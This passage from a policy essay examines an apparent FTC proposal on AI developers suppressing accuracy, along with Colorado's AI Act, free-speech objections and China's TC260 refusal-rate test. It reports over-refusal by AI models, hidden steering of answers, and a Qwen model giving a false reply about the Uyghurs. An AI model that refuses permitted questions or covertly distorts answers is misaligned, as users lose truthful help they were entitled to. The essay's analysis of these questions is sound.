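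ZwillGen's counterexample is facial recognition. Developers trained early systems mostly on white men's faces, and the systems did worse on women and people with darker skin. Better training data fixed much of this. Such a change can raise overall accuracy. Suppose a system correctly matches 99% of 900 people from well-represented groups and 70% of 100 people from a neglected one, for a total of 961 out of 1,000. If the developer adds more photographs of the neglected group, and the system then matches 95% of that group and does as well as before on everyone else, the total rises to 986.

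But the FTC's worry also has some basis. Suppose a bank asks an AI system which of 1,000 loan applicants will repay. The applicants fall into two groups of 500, and 450 people in the first group and 400 in the second would repay. A system that predicted perfectly would approve exactly those people. If its developer required equal numbers of approvals, say 425 from each group, the system would have to reject 25 people in the first group who would repay and approve 25 in the second who wouldn't. It would then be wrong about 50 applicants, even though the bank had asked only for the best prediction.

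A developer might have good reasons for the equal numbers. The second group may repay less often because of past discrimination, and the law may forbid a policy that perpetuates it. But those are reasons of fairness, so the developer can't present the change to the bank as an improvement in accuracy. Because "reducing bias" can describe the change to either the face-matching system or the loan system, an investigator can't rely on the programme's name and would need test results from before and after the change.

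### Colorado's law

The FTC's main legal example, Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, is closely related to loans. According to the FTC, the first version of the Act gave companies broad duties to avoid output that could have a "disparate impact", meaning it could harm one group more than another even if nobody intended this. The duties covered harm from a customer's foreseeable use of the output. Colorado replaced that version with a law enacted on 14 May 2026, according to Inside Privacy (2026), a law firm's blog. The FTC thinks the new law raises similar concerns, because an AI company might still be liable for discrimination resulting from customers' use of its product.

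A company that fears being sued might alter its AI system's answers without disclosing it. The FTC warns that this may be deceptive even when the company is trying to obey a state law, according to a reposted passage from its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The agency adds that federal law overrides the state law where the two conflict.

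Sayyed's answer to this is persuasive. A company deceives when what it says about its product doesn't match what the product does. So a company can change its loan predictions to satisfy Colorado, tell the bank that it has done so, and comply with both laws. The FTC's exception for disclosed aims makes this possible. Arnold & Porter suggest the FTC could reply that a law like Colorado's makes hidden distortion more likely and so obstructs what Congress wanted. But pressure to change an answer doesn't push a company to hide the change. In any case, a policy statement can't cancel a state law, and a court would have to decide whether state and federal law conflict.

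Inserra, Huddleston and Londono (2026) agree in *Public Comment re*, Cato's submission, that the FTC is right to draw attention to the free speech problems such laws raise. A company facing liability for discriminatory output may train its model differently, add caveats or refuse to answer. If it refuses to discuss a true statistic because a customer might misuse the figure, the state's law has helped to keep a true claim from readers. Cato nevertheless urges the FTC to show restraint, because an agency with broad powers over accuracy could cause speech problems of its own.

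### A government that judges accuracy

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF compare the proposal to a hypothetical policy for newspapers. An agency would announce that newspapers have promised to report the truth and that readers rely on this promise. It would then require any newspaper with an undisclosed ideological aim to change its editing or carry a prominent warning. Hardly anyone would call that consumer protection. The groups add that a later administration could use the same power against chatbots if it disliked their answers about vaccines or the climate.

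Arnold & Porter expect the FTC to reply that it is policing misleading commercial claims, which the First Amendment doesn't protect. The strength of this reply depends on what the agency would have to prove. It could show that an "unfiltered" chatbot had a filter by producing the advertisement and the instruction, without deciding whether Musk spreads misinformation. But to show that a developer had distorted the facts to correct "historical injustices", it would first have to say what the undistorted facts were, which would put a government agency in the position of ruling on history. The newspaper comparison is much stronger against the second kind of case.

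The choice of examples makes the worry worse. Sayyed notes that they all point towards "equity" and "left-wing ideology", while the FTC exempts some safety refusals without analysing them as deception. Yet an unannounced safety refusal also steers users away from what they asked for. Sayyed would state the rule neutrally, so that a hidden aim counts as deception only if evidence shows that users expected something else and that the difference mattered to them. By the symmetry test, an agency that pursued a developer for secretly favouring racial equality should be just as ready to pursue one that secretly protected the president. Frankfurt Kurnit give a reason to doubt that it would be: commissioners whom the president can dismiss at will are likely to follow his priorities closely.

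An unfinished policy creates no new legal duties, but a company might still quietly change its model to avoid an investigation, especially if the rule is vague. FIRE raised this fear when Missouri's attorney general wrote to developers about their chatbots' answers. Public Knowledge and its partners compare such pressure to informal threats that the Supreme Court has treated as restraints on speech.

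The same groups propose that the government could require companies to publish their system prompts. The text already exists, so a company wouldn't have to take sides or confess to an ideology. They cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants supported some openness of this kind. The Grok instruction shows how useful it can be, since xAI withdrew that line after users spotted it. But a published prompt doesn't reveal what a company taught its model in training, so a developer that wanted to hide its aims would move them there.

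The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, supports the FTC's plan but wants it to go further. FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) calls the plan "an important step" but says it overlooks foreign propaganda. State media publish a great deal for free, so their work often turns up in the text chatbots draw on. FDD wants assistants to say when an answer leans heavily on media controlled by a hostile government.

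FDD's label would fill a gap, because the FTC's theory covers deliberate steering, and a model can pick up Beijing's account of Xinjiang without anyone at the company intending it. The label also wouldn't require anyone to rule on whether the account is true. It would be fairly easy to apply when a chatbot searches the web and cites pages, but much harder for claims absorbed in training, since a developer usually can't trace a sentence back to the documents it came from. Someone would also have to decide which governments count as hostile.

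### China's rules on accuracy and refusal

China's rules for generative AI, in force since 15 August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. One article requires companies to uphold "core socialist values" and bans output that incites subversion, damages the country's image or undermines national unity, along with "false and harmful information". The same article requires companies to make their services more transparent and their output more accurate and reliable, and another calls for them to improve the truthfulness, objectivity and diversity of their training data. An earlier draft would have required output to be true and accurate, which no developer could have guaranteed.

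The demands to be accurate and to protect China's image are compatible when the question is about how a hammer falls, but they conflict over Liu Xiaobo. A full and accurate answer about his imprisonment could damage the country's image, and a company that gives one risks punishment, so the easiest way to satisfy both demands is to say nothing.

Chinese regulators evidently saw that companies might refuse too much. In February 2024 the national committee for cybersecurity standards, known as TC260, issued a technical document that tells companies how to test for it. The company builds a set of at least 500 questions that its model should refuse and another of at least 500 that it should not. It then draws at least 300 from each:

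| Set of questions | Required result | In a sample of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Should refuse | At least 95% refused | At least 285 refusals |
| Should not refuse | At most 5% refused | At most 15 refusals |

A company can run this test itself or hire someone else to, and submits the results when it registers its service with the authorities. China later turned the document into a national standard, which took effect in November 2025.

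The limit on refusals is unusual, because neither the FTC's proposal nor the rules of the three American developers set a number for how often a model may decline to answer. The limit also gives Chinese companies a reason not to block everything that sounds political, although their models still refuse a lot of criticism that officials have often tolerated. The questions a model should not refuse have to cover China's political system, beliefs, culture, ethnic groups, history and national heroes, as well as topics such as health and occupation, so a company can't pass by training its model to avoid China altogether.

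But the test sorts questions by subject and danger, and takes little account of whether the answer would be true. It resembles the invented audit without the columns for truth. A model could pass comfortably by refusing 290 questions about banned subjects, including some whose true answers are well known to historians outside China, and answering 295 questions about dynasties, festivals and health. In the audit, that model might look like System B, which withheld most of the sensitive truths.

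A low refusal rate also doesn't ensure that the answers are accurate. The TC260 document treats accuracy separately, as a concern for services with high safety needs, such as medical information. It describes inaccurate content as seriously at odds with scientific common sense or mainstream understanding. Although mainstream understanding is a reasonable guide to medicine in most countries, it is a poor guide to recent history where censors decide what most people can read. A model that repeated the official account of Xinjiang would meet this standard. Qwen's false reply about the Uyghurs would also help it stay under the 5% limit on refusals, because the reply isn't a refusal.
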